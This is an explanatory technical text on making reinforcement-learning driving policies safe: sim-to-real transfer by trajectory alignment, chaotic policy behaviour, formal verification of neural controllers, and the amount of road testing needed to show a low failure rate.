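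The researchers then ran the same network on two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes without further training, although the simulated car's wheelbase matched only that of the lighter vehicle. Separate software converted camera images and laser scans into the kind of map used in training. The 3-kilometre test track had hairpin bends, trees, containers, construction barriers and tall grass.

Each vehicle was to drive three laps. The lighter one completed them in dry daylight. The heavier one drove in evening rain, and on its last lap it stopped in front of a narrow gap it had driven through on the previous lap. The mapping software had marked too much of the gap as blocked, most likely because of the rain and fading light. Together, the two vehicles drove 17.3 kilometres without human intervention and reached 33.6 km/h. Steinecker and colleagues report no notable oscillations, even at top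 speed.

However, the vehicles did not carry out the policy's commands directly. When Steinecker and colleagues sent the commands straight to the heavier vehicle, it occasionally oscillated strongly and reacted late. In the run they show, it missed the first curve, drove towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it. They blame unmodelled delays, friction and errors in the bicycle model. They don't report how many such runs they made or how many failed, so the failure rate is unknown. The comparison does show that the same weights can drive a vehicle well or badly, depending on how the policy's commands are carried out.

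### A real car that follows a simulated one

The missing part was trajectory alignment, which Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, had developed the year before. The car's computer runs a small simulation during the drive:

1. It creates a virtual car with the same position, speed and steering angle as the real one.
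2. The policy drives the virtual car, which uses the bicycle model and so responds exactly as in training.
3. A Stanley controller, a standard formula for following a path, steers the real car onto the virtual car's path.
4. Another formula sets the real car's acceleration:

   a = a_v + 1.5 · Δs + 1.0 · Δv

Here a_v is the virtual car's acceleration, Δs is the distance to a point 0.1 seconds behind the virtual car, and Δv is the difference in speed. The virtual car waits for one step if the real car falls too far behind, and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

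In MILER, the software also shifts and rotates the map to match the virtual car's position before the policy receives it.

The policy's commands now act on a car without steering delay, so a high gain in the network no longer combines directly with the real car's delay. The delay instead affects the two tracking formulas, whose few gains an engineer can set by hand and analyse with ordinary control theory. The policy and the real car are still connected through the sensors, because they map obstacles from the real car's position.

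In the first test, the real car followed a manually recorded route of 1.9 kilometres at up to 40 km/h. It deviated from the virtual car's path by 2.9 centimetres on average and 18.5 centimetres at most. Its error along the path averaged 6.8 centimetres and peaked at 50 centimetres as it moved off.

The method works as long as the real car can do roughly what the virtual one does. Steinecker and colleagues warn that it may fail when a car drifts, because the bicycle model no longer describes the motion, and they suggest restarting the virtual car from the real one's state if the two get too far apart. They also expect the method to work despite changes in tyres, road friction and weather. The wet laps in MILER partly support this, but sideways acceleration there never exceeded 2.2 m/s², less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration. Neither test shows what happens when the tyres lose their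 grip.

Trajectory alignment also makes the finished system less model-free than its training method, because the bicycle model runs throughout every drive. But unlike a safety filter, trajectory alignment doesn't check whether the policy's plan is safe.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A network produces a command for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Because that command was never tested in training, it may be far too strong or in the wrong direction. On ice, for example, the front tyres may be sliding, so turning the wheel further no longer turns the car. A policy trained only on the bicycle model could keep turning the wheel, making the car swerve when the tyres grip again.

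Salvi and Krovi expect such mismatches to grow with vehicle size, because friction and tyre behaviour matter more in larger vehicles. This is a reason to be cautious about results from one-tenth-scale cars.

The MILER vehicle that stopped in the rain failed safely because the error in its map was an obstacle that wasn't there. The opposite error, marking a real obstacle as free ground, could cause a crash even with a stable steering loop.

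Steinecker and colleagues measured how much of the difference in driving between their two vehicles came from the maps. On an easier 1.8-kilometre route, the vehicles' paths were 12.4 centimetres apart on average when each used its own sensors and 7.8 centimetres apart when both used the same stored map. The shared map also reduced the average difference in speed from 0.32 to 0.15 metres per second. Errors in perception therefore affected the driving about as much as the differences in weight, wheelbase and steering hardware.

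Developers can reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs a policy meets by varying the training conditions. In MILER, each episode began with random errors in position, heading, speed and steering, so the policy also learned to recover from states its own driving would rarely produce. But this helps only with variations that the developers thought to include.

### High scores and chaotic motion

A policy can score well even though its motion depends on differences too small to measure. Researchers quantify this with the Lyapunov exponent λ. If two runs start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

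d(t) = d₀ · e^(λt)

The runs converge if the exponent is negative, as they do in a stable loop, and separate exponentially if it is positive. If the separation stays within bounds, the motion is chaotic.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents on seven simulated tasks for policies trained with SAC, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model. In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced stable motion, while Dreamer V3 was slightly chaotic. In the four harder tasks, which involved standing, walking and running on two legs, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion, so learning a model did not prevent it.

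Dreamer V3's walking policy earned about 949 of a possible 1,000 points and had an exponent of 0.16. At that rate, a difference between two runs doubles about every four steps and grows about 3,000-fold in 50 steps. A SAC policy controlled the same walker from two starting positions whose torso angles differed by no more than a thousandth of a degree. The two runs separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably.

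This sensitivity is related to the rough returns that Wang, Herbert and Gao found in training, because a system that magnifies tiny changes in state also magnifies tiny changes in the policy. According to Young and Pugeault's summary of that work, the return becomes a fractal function of the policy's weights once the exponent exceeds −ln γ, which is only about 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

A vehicle can move chaotically and still be under control. A walker can stay upright while the timing of its steps is unpredictable, and a car could wander unpredictably within 5 centimetres of the lane centre without endangering anyone. The practical problem is that repeating the same test may give a different result, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will also be good.

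Young and Pugeault reduced the chaos by penalising Dreamer V3 when its model's predictions of the same future spread apart. This cut the exponent for the standing task from 0.17 to 0.07 and hardly changed the score. It also made the policies more resistant to sensor noise in four of the six tasks where they tested this. But the exponent remained positive in six of the seven tasks, and it rose in one.

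None of these tasks involves a vehicle. Walking may be especially difficult because the forces change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, whereas a car's tyres normally stay on the road. Lane keeping at moderate speed could be more like balancing the pole, where SAC and TD3 were stable. Researchers could find out by measuring the exponents of driving policies in a simulator that includes delays and tyre slip.

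### How much instability remains

Suppose a policy's residual instability, the risk that remains after testing, is a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of losing control in each kilometre. If kilometres are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control in n kilometres is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Distance | Chance of at least one loss of control |
|---|---|
| 17.3 km | 0.2% |
| 1,000 km | 10% |
| 10,000 km | 63% |
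| 50,000 km | 99% |

A private car may cover 10,000 kilometres in a year. At a rate of about one loss of control per 10,000 kilometres, a fleet of 100,000 such cars would have about 100,000 losses of control a year.

Kilometres driven on real roads aren't independent trials. An unstable response may occur only on wet bends above a certain speed. If those bends make up 1 per cent of the distance and carry all the risk, an average rate of 1 unstable response in 10,000 kilometres means a rate of 1 in 100 on the bends and zero everywhere else. A test in dry weather would find nothing, however long it lasted. Cars that run the same policy also share its weaknesses, so a bend that destabilises one is likely to destabilise the others in the same conditions.

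Road tests are a good way to find instability that is present all the time. If the delay is too long for the policy's normal gain, the car starts to weave within seconds, and the MILER vehicle under direct control got no further than the first curve. The 17.3 kilometres driven with trajectory alignment are therefore good evidence that the method fixed this kind of instability on those two vehicles at those speeds.

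Short test drives provide very little evidence about rare failures. A policy that lost control once every 20 kilometres on average would still drive 17.3 kilometres without a failure about four times in ten. A later section covers how far a car has to drive to rule out a given failure rate, but the distances published for reinforcement-learning policies are far too short to confirm a rate like 1 in 10,000.

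The number of interventions isn't a direct measure of instability either. A safety driver may take over because of a wrong turn, which has nothing to do with the control loop, and may not intervene when the vehicle weaves slightly. Developers would need to publish the distance driven at each speed and in each kind of weather, together with every case of growing oscillation in the recorded steering, before anyone could estimate the residual instability.

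## What can be proved about a neural driving policy

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, for example that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall. A single proof can cover every starting position across a lane, while a test drive covers only one, with one sequence of events.

To prove anything about a car's path, an engineer has to calculate where each command takes the car. That requires a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which model-free training never produces. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) identifies this obstacle for its own method of proof, which needs the transition function that a reinforcement learner lacks. The engineer has to add a model afterwards, and the proof holds only where that model is accurate.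 If the policy trained in a simulator, the simulator's equations can serve as the model, but then the proof shares the simulator's errors.

### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach from given starting states. It repeats a short calculation:

1. Take the set of states the car might be in, for example every offset from 10 centimetres left of the lane centre to 20 centimetres right of it.
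2. Calculate bounds on the commands the network could give anywhere in that set.
3. Put the states and commands through the vehicle equations to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps any unsafe states. If not, start again from the new set, until the calculation has covered the required time.

A network with two neurons is small enough to do by hand. Both are ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With x as the offset to the right in metres and u as the sideways speed in metres per second, the network is

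h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, −x),  u = 4h₂ − 4h₁

The policy from the previous section moves the car back at four times its offset x per second. Over a tenth of a second, the offset becomes x′ = x + 0.1u.

If x lies between −0.1 and 0.2, then h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.1. The command u therefore lies between −0.8 and 0.4. Adding a tenth of u to x gives the next offset, which lies between −0.18 and 0.24.

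But the network's output is −4x, so the true next offset is 0.6x, which lies between −0.06 and 0.12. The calculated range grew even though the real one shrank, because the calculation combined the leftmost position with the strongest command to the left, which the policy gives only on the far right. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains all reachable states and some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the car is safe in the model, but an overlap may be a false alarm because the unsafe states in the set may be unreachable.

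The excess grows with each step. After four steps, the calculated range is −0.57 to 0.58 metres. If the car must stay within half a metre of the centre, the proof fails, although the modelled car would be less than 3 centimetres off by then.

Splitting the starting set into three pieces of 10 centimetres each gives a combined range of −0.10 to 0.16 after the first step, which is much closer to the true range. But with four state variables, each cut into ten pieces, there are 10,000 sets to follow. Another remedy is a Taylor model, which describes the next state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. Here it would keep the expression 0.6x and lose no precision.

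### Why exact verification is hard

Engineers accept over-approximation because exact answers can take far too long to compute. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons do which, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 neurons.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The underlying reason is that ReLU neurons can do logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression

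1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Since 1 − a turns a "yes" into a "no", a network can represent a long list of conditions of the form "a, or b, or not c". Finding an input that meets all the conditions is a classic NP-complete problem. A proposed answer is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

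Many practical cases are easier than the worst one. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, the standard way of solving linear problems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex allows temporary mismatches between a neuron's input and output and repairs them as it goes. It may have to split some neurons into separate "on" and "off" cases, but often needs no splits. Katz and colleagues tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. These networks were ten times as large as those earlier tools could handle.

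Such a result covers only the network's outputs, not how the car moves in response to them. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, point out that reachability is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. No program can give the right answer for all such systems, so tools that analyze complete vehicles have to approximate.

### All images of a pedestrian

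Camera input adds a difficulty that more computing power would not remove. An engineer can write "every offset between −0.1 and 0.2 metres" as an interval, but "all images of a pedestrian" has no formal definition. Researchers often substitute all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. That set is precisely defined, but it does not match the set of images that show a pedestrian. At dusk, nearly every pixel changes a lot even though the pedestrian is still there. Changing only a few pixels, on the other hand, can erase a distant pedestrian from the picture.

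Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, also warn that pixel distances may be meaningless for the driving task. They model the camera in two parts: one calculates the image an ideal camera would produce in each state, and the other learns from data how real conditions alter that image. They applied this to mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy received a small image and the car's speed, and they verified that the car reaches the goal under a range of blur and contrast.

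The proof covers a defined set of images, all those that the two models can generate. Whether that set includes the images a real camera would take has to be tested empirically. Covering a street scene would also require models of people, clothing, vehicles and weather, and Waite and colleagues left even other moving road users to future work.

The requirement needs a formal definition too. "Give way to a pedestrian who wants to cross" lacks one, unlike "stay 30 centimetres from the wall". In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed at the time. They write that a specification for learned software, unlike one for ordinary software, has to cover the data and the training as well as the code.

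### Twelve policies in one hallway

Ivanov and colleagues verified policies in a model and then tested them on a real one-tenth-scale racing car, so their results show how well a proof holds outside its model. The car drove through a hallway with a right-angled turn. The policies steered using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The throttle was constant, and the top speed was about 2.4 metres per second.

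The model combined the bicycle model, which described the car's motion, with trigonometry that gave the length of each lidar ray. A ray that meets a wall at an angle α from the perpendicular has length d / cos α, where d is the distance to the wall. If the wall is 1 metre away and the ray points straight at it, an error of 1 degree in the car's heading changes the reading by about 0.15 millimetres. At 75 degrees, the same error changes it by 27 centimetres. At oblique angles, a small uncertainty in heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty in the policy's input.

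Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve policies to drive a car using 21 lidar rays, six with DDPG and six with its refinement TD3. They then used their tool, Verisig, to check whether the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range, would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. Verisig verified seven of the policies, failed to finish on four, and crashed on one.

Each policy then drove the real car ten times in the hallway as it was, and ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered. A run was safe if the car did not hit a wall. Adding up their results by training algorithm and proof gives:

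| Algorithm | Verified | Policies | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | no | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | no | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One verified policy hit the wall in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. The proof was correct for its model, but the model left out reflections. When a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but could not train a policy that coped with the missing rays.

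When the reflective surfaces were covered, the hallway closely matched the model and about 90 per cent of runs were safe. Verified policies were safe in 91 per cent of these runs and unverified ones in 90 per cent, so the figures don't support the strong correlation between verification and safe driving that Ivanov and colleagues infer. Verisig can fail to verify a safe policy if its over-approximation grows too large.

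The effort a proof took was more informative than whether it succeeded. Verisig verified the TD3 policies with starting sets 0.5 centimetres wide, but needed sets of 0.2 centimetres for the two DDPG policies. A policy that needs smaller sets tends to react more strongly to small differences in its input, and on the real car, reflections disrupted only the two DDPG policies. With so few policies, though, the difference could also come from something else about the two algorithms.

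Verisig could handle at most 41 lidar rays, out of 1,081 in a full scan. Analysing seven seconds of driving with 41 rays required 100 starting sets, which averaged more than three hours each, or about two weeks in total on a single processor core. Two of the 100 calculations had not finished after a day and were abandoned, which leaves 4 millimetres of the starting range unproved. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time in these tests. Most of the rest was spent modelling the car and the lidar, because a ray that might hit either of two walls splits the calculation in two.

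### Bounding the gap between model and car

One response to the crashes is to model the reflections. Waite and colleagues trained a classifier on lidar recordings from the same project to predict which rays a surface would reflect, then set those rays to the maximum range. They added a denoiser, which translates disturbed readings back into ideal ones, and verified that the car could then drive safely despite the modelled reflections. The new proof depends on the classifier correctly predicting where reflections occur.

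Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, instead estimated how much worse a policy could get when it leaves the model. For each drive, they recorded how far the car overstepped its minimum distance from the walls at the worst moment. A negative value means that it kept some margin. Their risk figure is the value that nine drives out of ten do not exceed. They showed that

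risk in the new system ≤ risk in the model + risk of the difference in path

where the last term is the same nine-in-ten figure for the largest distance between two drives, one in each system, with the same random events.

They simulated 50,000 drives for each policy and lidar model. To be 95 per cent confident of the nine-in-ten figure, they read off the value that 91.6 per cent of the simulated drives stayed below. For the bound, the model was a simulator that removed five random lidar rays per drive. The new system was a generative network trained on real lidar recordings. All figures are in metres:

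| Policy | Risk with ideal lidar | Risk with learned lidar | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DDPG) | −0.091 | 0.122 | 2.02 |
| 2 (TD3) | −0.059 | 0.085 | 1.83 |
| 3 (DDPG) | −0.037 | 0.119 | 1.57 |
| 4 (DDPG) | −0.091 | 0.106 | 1.59 |
| 5 (TD3) | −0.067 | 0.080 | 0.94 |
| 6 (TD3) | −0.050 | 0.055 | 0.81 |

Policy 1 looked safest with ideal lidar and was the worst with realistic lidar, so a ranking in the simpler simulator would have misled the engineers. The bounds did pick out the two best policies, but they are too loose to be useful as guarantees, because no policy could have passed. For policy 6, the path difference alone contributes 78 centimetres to the bound, while the largest safety margin of any policy, even with ideal lidar, was 9 centimetres.

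The method also doesn't extend to the real car. The learned lidar model was the closest of the three to the real sensor, but it was still a simulation. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to pair a simulated drive with a real one that has the same random events. An engineer with recordings of enough real drives can estimate the risk directly from them.

A newer study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), combines measured errors with reachability analysis. Its one-tenth-scale car also takes a turn using 21 lidar rays. A neural network and a filter that tracks position estimate the car's heading and distance relative to a reference path, and a separate controller steers. The analysis uses a statistical bound on the error of these estimates instead of following sets of lidar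 readings through the network.

Conformal prediction supplies the bound. Suppose an engineer records the largest error in each of 999 drives and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The largest error in another drive under the same conditions has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the 950th value. Reachability analysis can then allow for any error up to that value. The study calculates separate bounds for nine regions, so that large errors in one region don't raise the bounds for the others. This method makes much larger perception networks manageable, but the result holds only with a certain probability, and only if future drives resemble the recorded ones. New reflective panels in the hallway, for example, would invalidate the bound.

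### Guarantees that allow for chance

A guarantee that covers faults and disturbances also needs probabilities. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. They divide the possible states into boxes and work out which boxes each action could lead to, including cases where a fault stops the action or repeats it. Where a box contains several possibilities, they assume the worst. An engineer using the method has to supply the equations of motion and the probability of each fault. Bacci and Parker tested it on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart.

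An engineer who has no equations of motion for the vehicle can learn a model from data. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, train a network to predict the next state and estimate the range of its error from held-out data. Their reachability analysis then assumes that the error always takes the most harmful value in that range. If the policy is unsafe from some starting states, they work backwards from the unsafe region to find the starting states that avoid it. The error estimate is the weak point, because data from dry roads will not show how wrong the model is on ice.

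Yang and colleagues show how quickly doubts about a learned model add up. Their guarantee is a lower limit on the reward a policy earns while an adversary disturbs its observations. From this limit they subtract, among other things,

(1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) · C

where δ is the chance that the model's error exceeds its stated bound in a single step, T is the number of steps, and C is a constant. Suppose δ is 1 in 1,000. Over ten steps, the deduction is 1 per cent of C. Over 600 steps, a minute of driving at ten commands per second, it is 45 per cent.

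### Training policies that are easier to verify

All of these methods examine a finished policy. Developers can also train a policy with the proof in mind.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) passes whole sets of inputs through the network during training, where ordinary training passes one input at a time. A set might contain every sensor reading within 2 centimetres of the true offset, and training penalises the policy for the size of the resulting set of commands. In the two-neuron example, an uncertainty of 2 centimetres either way changes the command by up to 0.08 metres per second. With ten times the gain, the change would be up to 0.8 metres per second. The penalty pushes the policy towards the lower gain, which keeps the sets small when the verifier later follows them through the loop.

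CAPS, the smoothing method described earlier, has a similar aim but compares each state with only one altered copy. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful alteration and trains the policy against it, but according to Wendl and colleagues, this protects the policy only against the kind of attack used in training. In the best case, verification tools could handle input disturbances nine times larger for policies trained with Wendl and colleagues' method than for ordinarily trained ones. Verifying the closed loop still requires a model of the vehicle.

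Another option is to train a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that always falls, at the same time as the policy. One common procedure has three steps:

1. Train a policy π and a second network V so that V falls at many sampled states, that is, V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x), where f is the vehicle model.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region of interest for a state where V does not fall.
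3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the training data and continue. If it proves that there are none, V certifies that the policy is stable in any part of the region that the car cannot leave while V is falling.

The certificate depends on f but can tolerate some error in it. In the two-neuron example, V = x² works because each step multiplies the offset by 0.6. If the real car responded c times as strongly to each command, the factor would be 1 − 0.4c, and V would still fall for any c between 0 and 5. That margin does not account for steering delay, because the example has none.

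The search in step 2 has to cover the policy, V and the vehicle model together, so it runs into the same computing problems as other exact proofs. Some researchers learn related safety certificates directly from camera images, but Waite and colleagues note that these have no worst-case guarantee. *NeoRacer* (2026) presents a standardised 1:12-scale racing car and proposes using it to test whether the assumptions behind certified controllers hold on real hardware.

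Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*, changed the form of the policy itself. Their starting point was model predictive control (MPC), the method from the first section that replans with a model after every command. If the model is linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, each plan is the solution of a quadratic program:

minimise ½ yᵀPy + qᵀy, subject to Hy + b ≥ 0

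Here y is the list of planned commands, and the inequality keeps the commands and the predicted states within their limits. An engineer normally calculates P, q, H and b from A and B. Lu and colleagues keep the same form but learn these values by reinforcement learning. P and H are the same in every state, while q and b are linear functions of the state. About ten rounds of an approximate solver are enough, each a linear calculation followed by a ReLU. The result resembles a small neural network, which PPO, SAC or DDPG can train in the usual way.

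Because the controller has this restricted form, Lu and colleagues can prove that it is asymptotically stable and persistently feasible. Persistent feasibility means that the controller never reaches a state where no command satisfies the limits. In their numerical examples, it performed about as well as MPC and ordinary neural policies, with less computation than MPC and fewer learned parameters than the neural policies. The proofs apply only to linear systems, so they don't cover the team's test on a real drifting vehicle, whose motion is far from linear. The test does show that the controller can handle a hard task.

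### How large a system the proofs can handle

The main guarantees rest on these assumptions:

| Work | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | no close approach to a wall for 7 seconds | bicycle model, known walls, no reflections | 21 lidar rays with two layers of 128 neurons, or 41 rays with two layers of 64 |
| Bacci and Parker | a limit on the chance of failure within a set number of steps | known equations and fault probabilities | pole on a cart, pendulum |
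| Yang and colleagues | a minimum average reward under disturbed observations, with high probability | bounded error in the learned model | simulated walking and running robots |
| Lu and colleagues | stability and respect for limits | linear system | real drifting vehicle, outside the proof |
| *Statistical-Symbolic Verification* | safe passage through a turn, with a chosen probability | new drives resemble recorded ones, no tyre slip | one-tenth-scale car with 21 lidar rays |

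In December 2025, researchers were still verifying a one-tenth-scale car in a single turn, with the same 21 lidar rays as most of the 2019 tests but a more complex perception system. The largest policy that Ivanov and colleagues verified has about 19,000 weights. Xiaomi's DriveRL has roughly 300 times as many and drives among up to 96 other road users, each of which would need its own model before a proof could begin.

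Engineers can also prove properties of the parts around the network without verifying the network itself. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), for example, verifies the switch that hands control to a simpler backup controller when the learned policy's input arrives late. The switch has only a few states and clocks, so a model checker can examine all its possible behaviour, however large the network is.

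## How much testing it takes to show that a policy is safe

Testing is the usual alternative to proof. Engineers let the finished vehicle drive, count its failures and use statistics to estimate how often it will fail in future. This works for a network of any size, and nobody has to write equations for the tyres or for other drivers, because the test includes the real ones. But the result is a probability, and it applies only to driving that resembles the test.

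### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each kilometre, independently of every other kilometre. The chance that it drives n kilometres without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

At 95 per cent confidence, engineers rule out every value of p that would have given such a clean record a chance of less than 5 per cent. The borderline value satisfies

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

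By the rule of three, n kilometres without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/n per kilometre. The argument is the same as for five good training runs in a row, but with an approximation that works when n is large.

To show that a policy fails less than once per 10 million kilometres, a car has to drive 30 million kilometres without a failure. At 50 km/h, day and night, that would take one car 68 years, or 100 cars about eight months. The two MILER vehicles drove 17.3 kilometres without losing control, which supports a rate of at most one loss of control per 5.8 kilometres.

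If a failure occurs during the test, the test must run longer to support the same claim. The limit is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so the test must cover 47 or 63 million kilometres, respectively.

A policy that only just meets the target is also unlikely to pass the test. A policy that fails on average once per 10 million kilometres has a 5 per cent chance of driving 30 million without a failure, and one ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe.

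### Kalra and Paddock's sum for road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the classic application of this reasoning. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years, and Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet that large.

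The latest full-year rate is almost the same. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives only 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is a poor guide to the full year. NHTSA also gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2014, but 1.08 for that whole year.

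Kalra and Paddock asked two further questions, and the new rate hardly changes any of the answers:

| What the test should show | Miles at the 2013 rate | Miles at the 2025 rate | Time for 100 cars at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 272 million | 12 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 8.7 billion | 400 years |
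| The death rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11.3 billion | 11.2 billion | 510 years |

The second row follows from the number of deaths the test has to record. Estimating any rate to within 20 per cent takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. The distance in the third row is

n = λ · (2.487 / (h − λ))²

where h is the human death rate and λ the lower rate of the automated cars. The number 2.487 combines 95 per cent confidence with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Because the difference h − λ is squared in the denominator, small improvements are very hard to demonstrate. Showing that cars are 5 per cent safer would take 215 billion miles at the 2013 rate.

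A regulator could accept a weaker claim. Suppose the cars really are 20 per cent safer, but the developer only has to show that they are no more than 20 per cent worse than human drivers. The gap in the formula then doubles, so the required distance falls to a quarter, about 2.8 billion miles.

Injuries and ordinary crashes are much easier to measure because they happen more often. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough for the first kind of claim. At 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough.

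Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Many crashes go unreported, and the human death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

### What retraining does to old kilometres

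The rule of three assumes that the policy stays the same throughout the test kilometres. When engineers change one module of conventional software, they can often work out which functions the change affects and repeat only the tests for those functions. They can't do this after retraining a network, because a change meant to improve stopping at crossings may also alter how the car merges onto a motorway. A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, therefore treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again.

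Suppose a carmaker releases a new policy every month. It would need about 820 cars driving nonstop at 50 km/h to test each policy for 30 million kilometres before the next is ready. With 100 cars, it would cover 3.65 million kilometres a month, enough to support a claim of at most one failure per 1.2 million kilometres. If it also retrains the policy after every failure, it has to start counting kilometres again each time.

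Discarding all the test distance driven with the old policy is too strict. If the new policy gives nearly the same commands as the old one on recorded drives, most of what the old tests showed probably still holds. But to decide how much of the old distance to count, engineers need a limit on how differently the two policies might behave. Comparing commands on recordings doesn't provide that limit, because small steering differences can take the car into situations the recordings don't cover, as in imitation learning.

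A test gives weaker evidence about safety in rare conditions than about safety overall. Suppose heavy snow makes up 1 per cent of all driving. A test of 30 million kilometres with a realistic mix of weather then includes 300,000 kilometres of heavy snow. If the car never fails, the test supports a claim of at most one failure per 100,000 kilometres in those conditions. This claim is 100 times weaker than the one for driving as a whole, but people in snowy regions depend on it.

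If 1,000 cars drive all the snowy kilometres during the same two storms, the test is also closer to two independent trials than to 300,000. Testing each of 20 conditions to the full standard would take 600 million kilometres.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Engineers can avoid most of this driving by simulating dangerous events far more often than they happen on the road, then correcting the result for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

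For example, suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one drive out of 10,000. The policy crashes in 1 per cent of those drives and in no others, so the true crash rate is one per million drives. An ordinary simulation would need about 100 million drives to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent.

Now suppose an engineer makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the simulated drives. After 20,000 drives, about 10,000 have included hard braking and about 100 have ended in a crash. Hard braking is 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

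100 × (0.0001 / 0.5) / 20,000 = 0.000001

The result is again one crash per million drives, obtained from 5,000 times fewer drives. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the real probability of the event divided by its probability in the simulation.

According to *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), choosing which events to make more common is the critical step. Suppose the policy also crashes whenever a motorcycle cuts in at a certain angle, which happens in one drive out of 100,000. This causes ten times as many crashes as hard braking. But 20,000 drives have only an 18 per cent chance of including such a cut-in, so the engineer would probably report one crash per million drives when the true rate is eleven. One known remedy is to find the most likely scenario in each separate group of dangerous ones and make those scenarios more common. Researchers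 have used this approach for lane changes and following another car.

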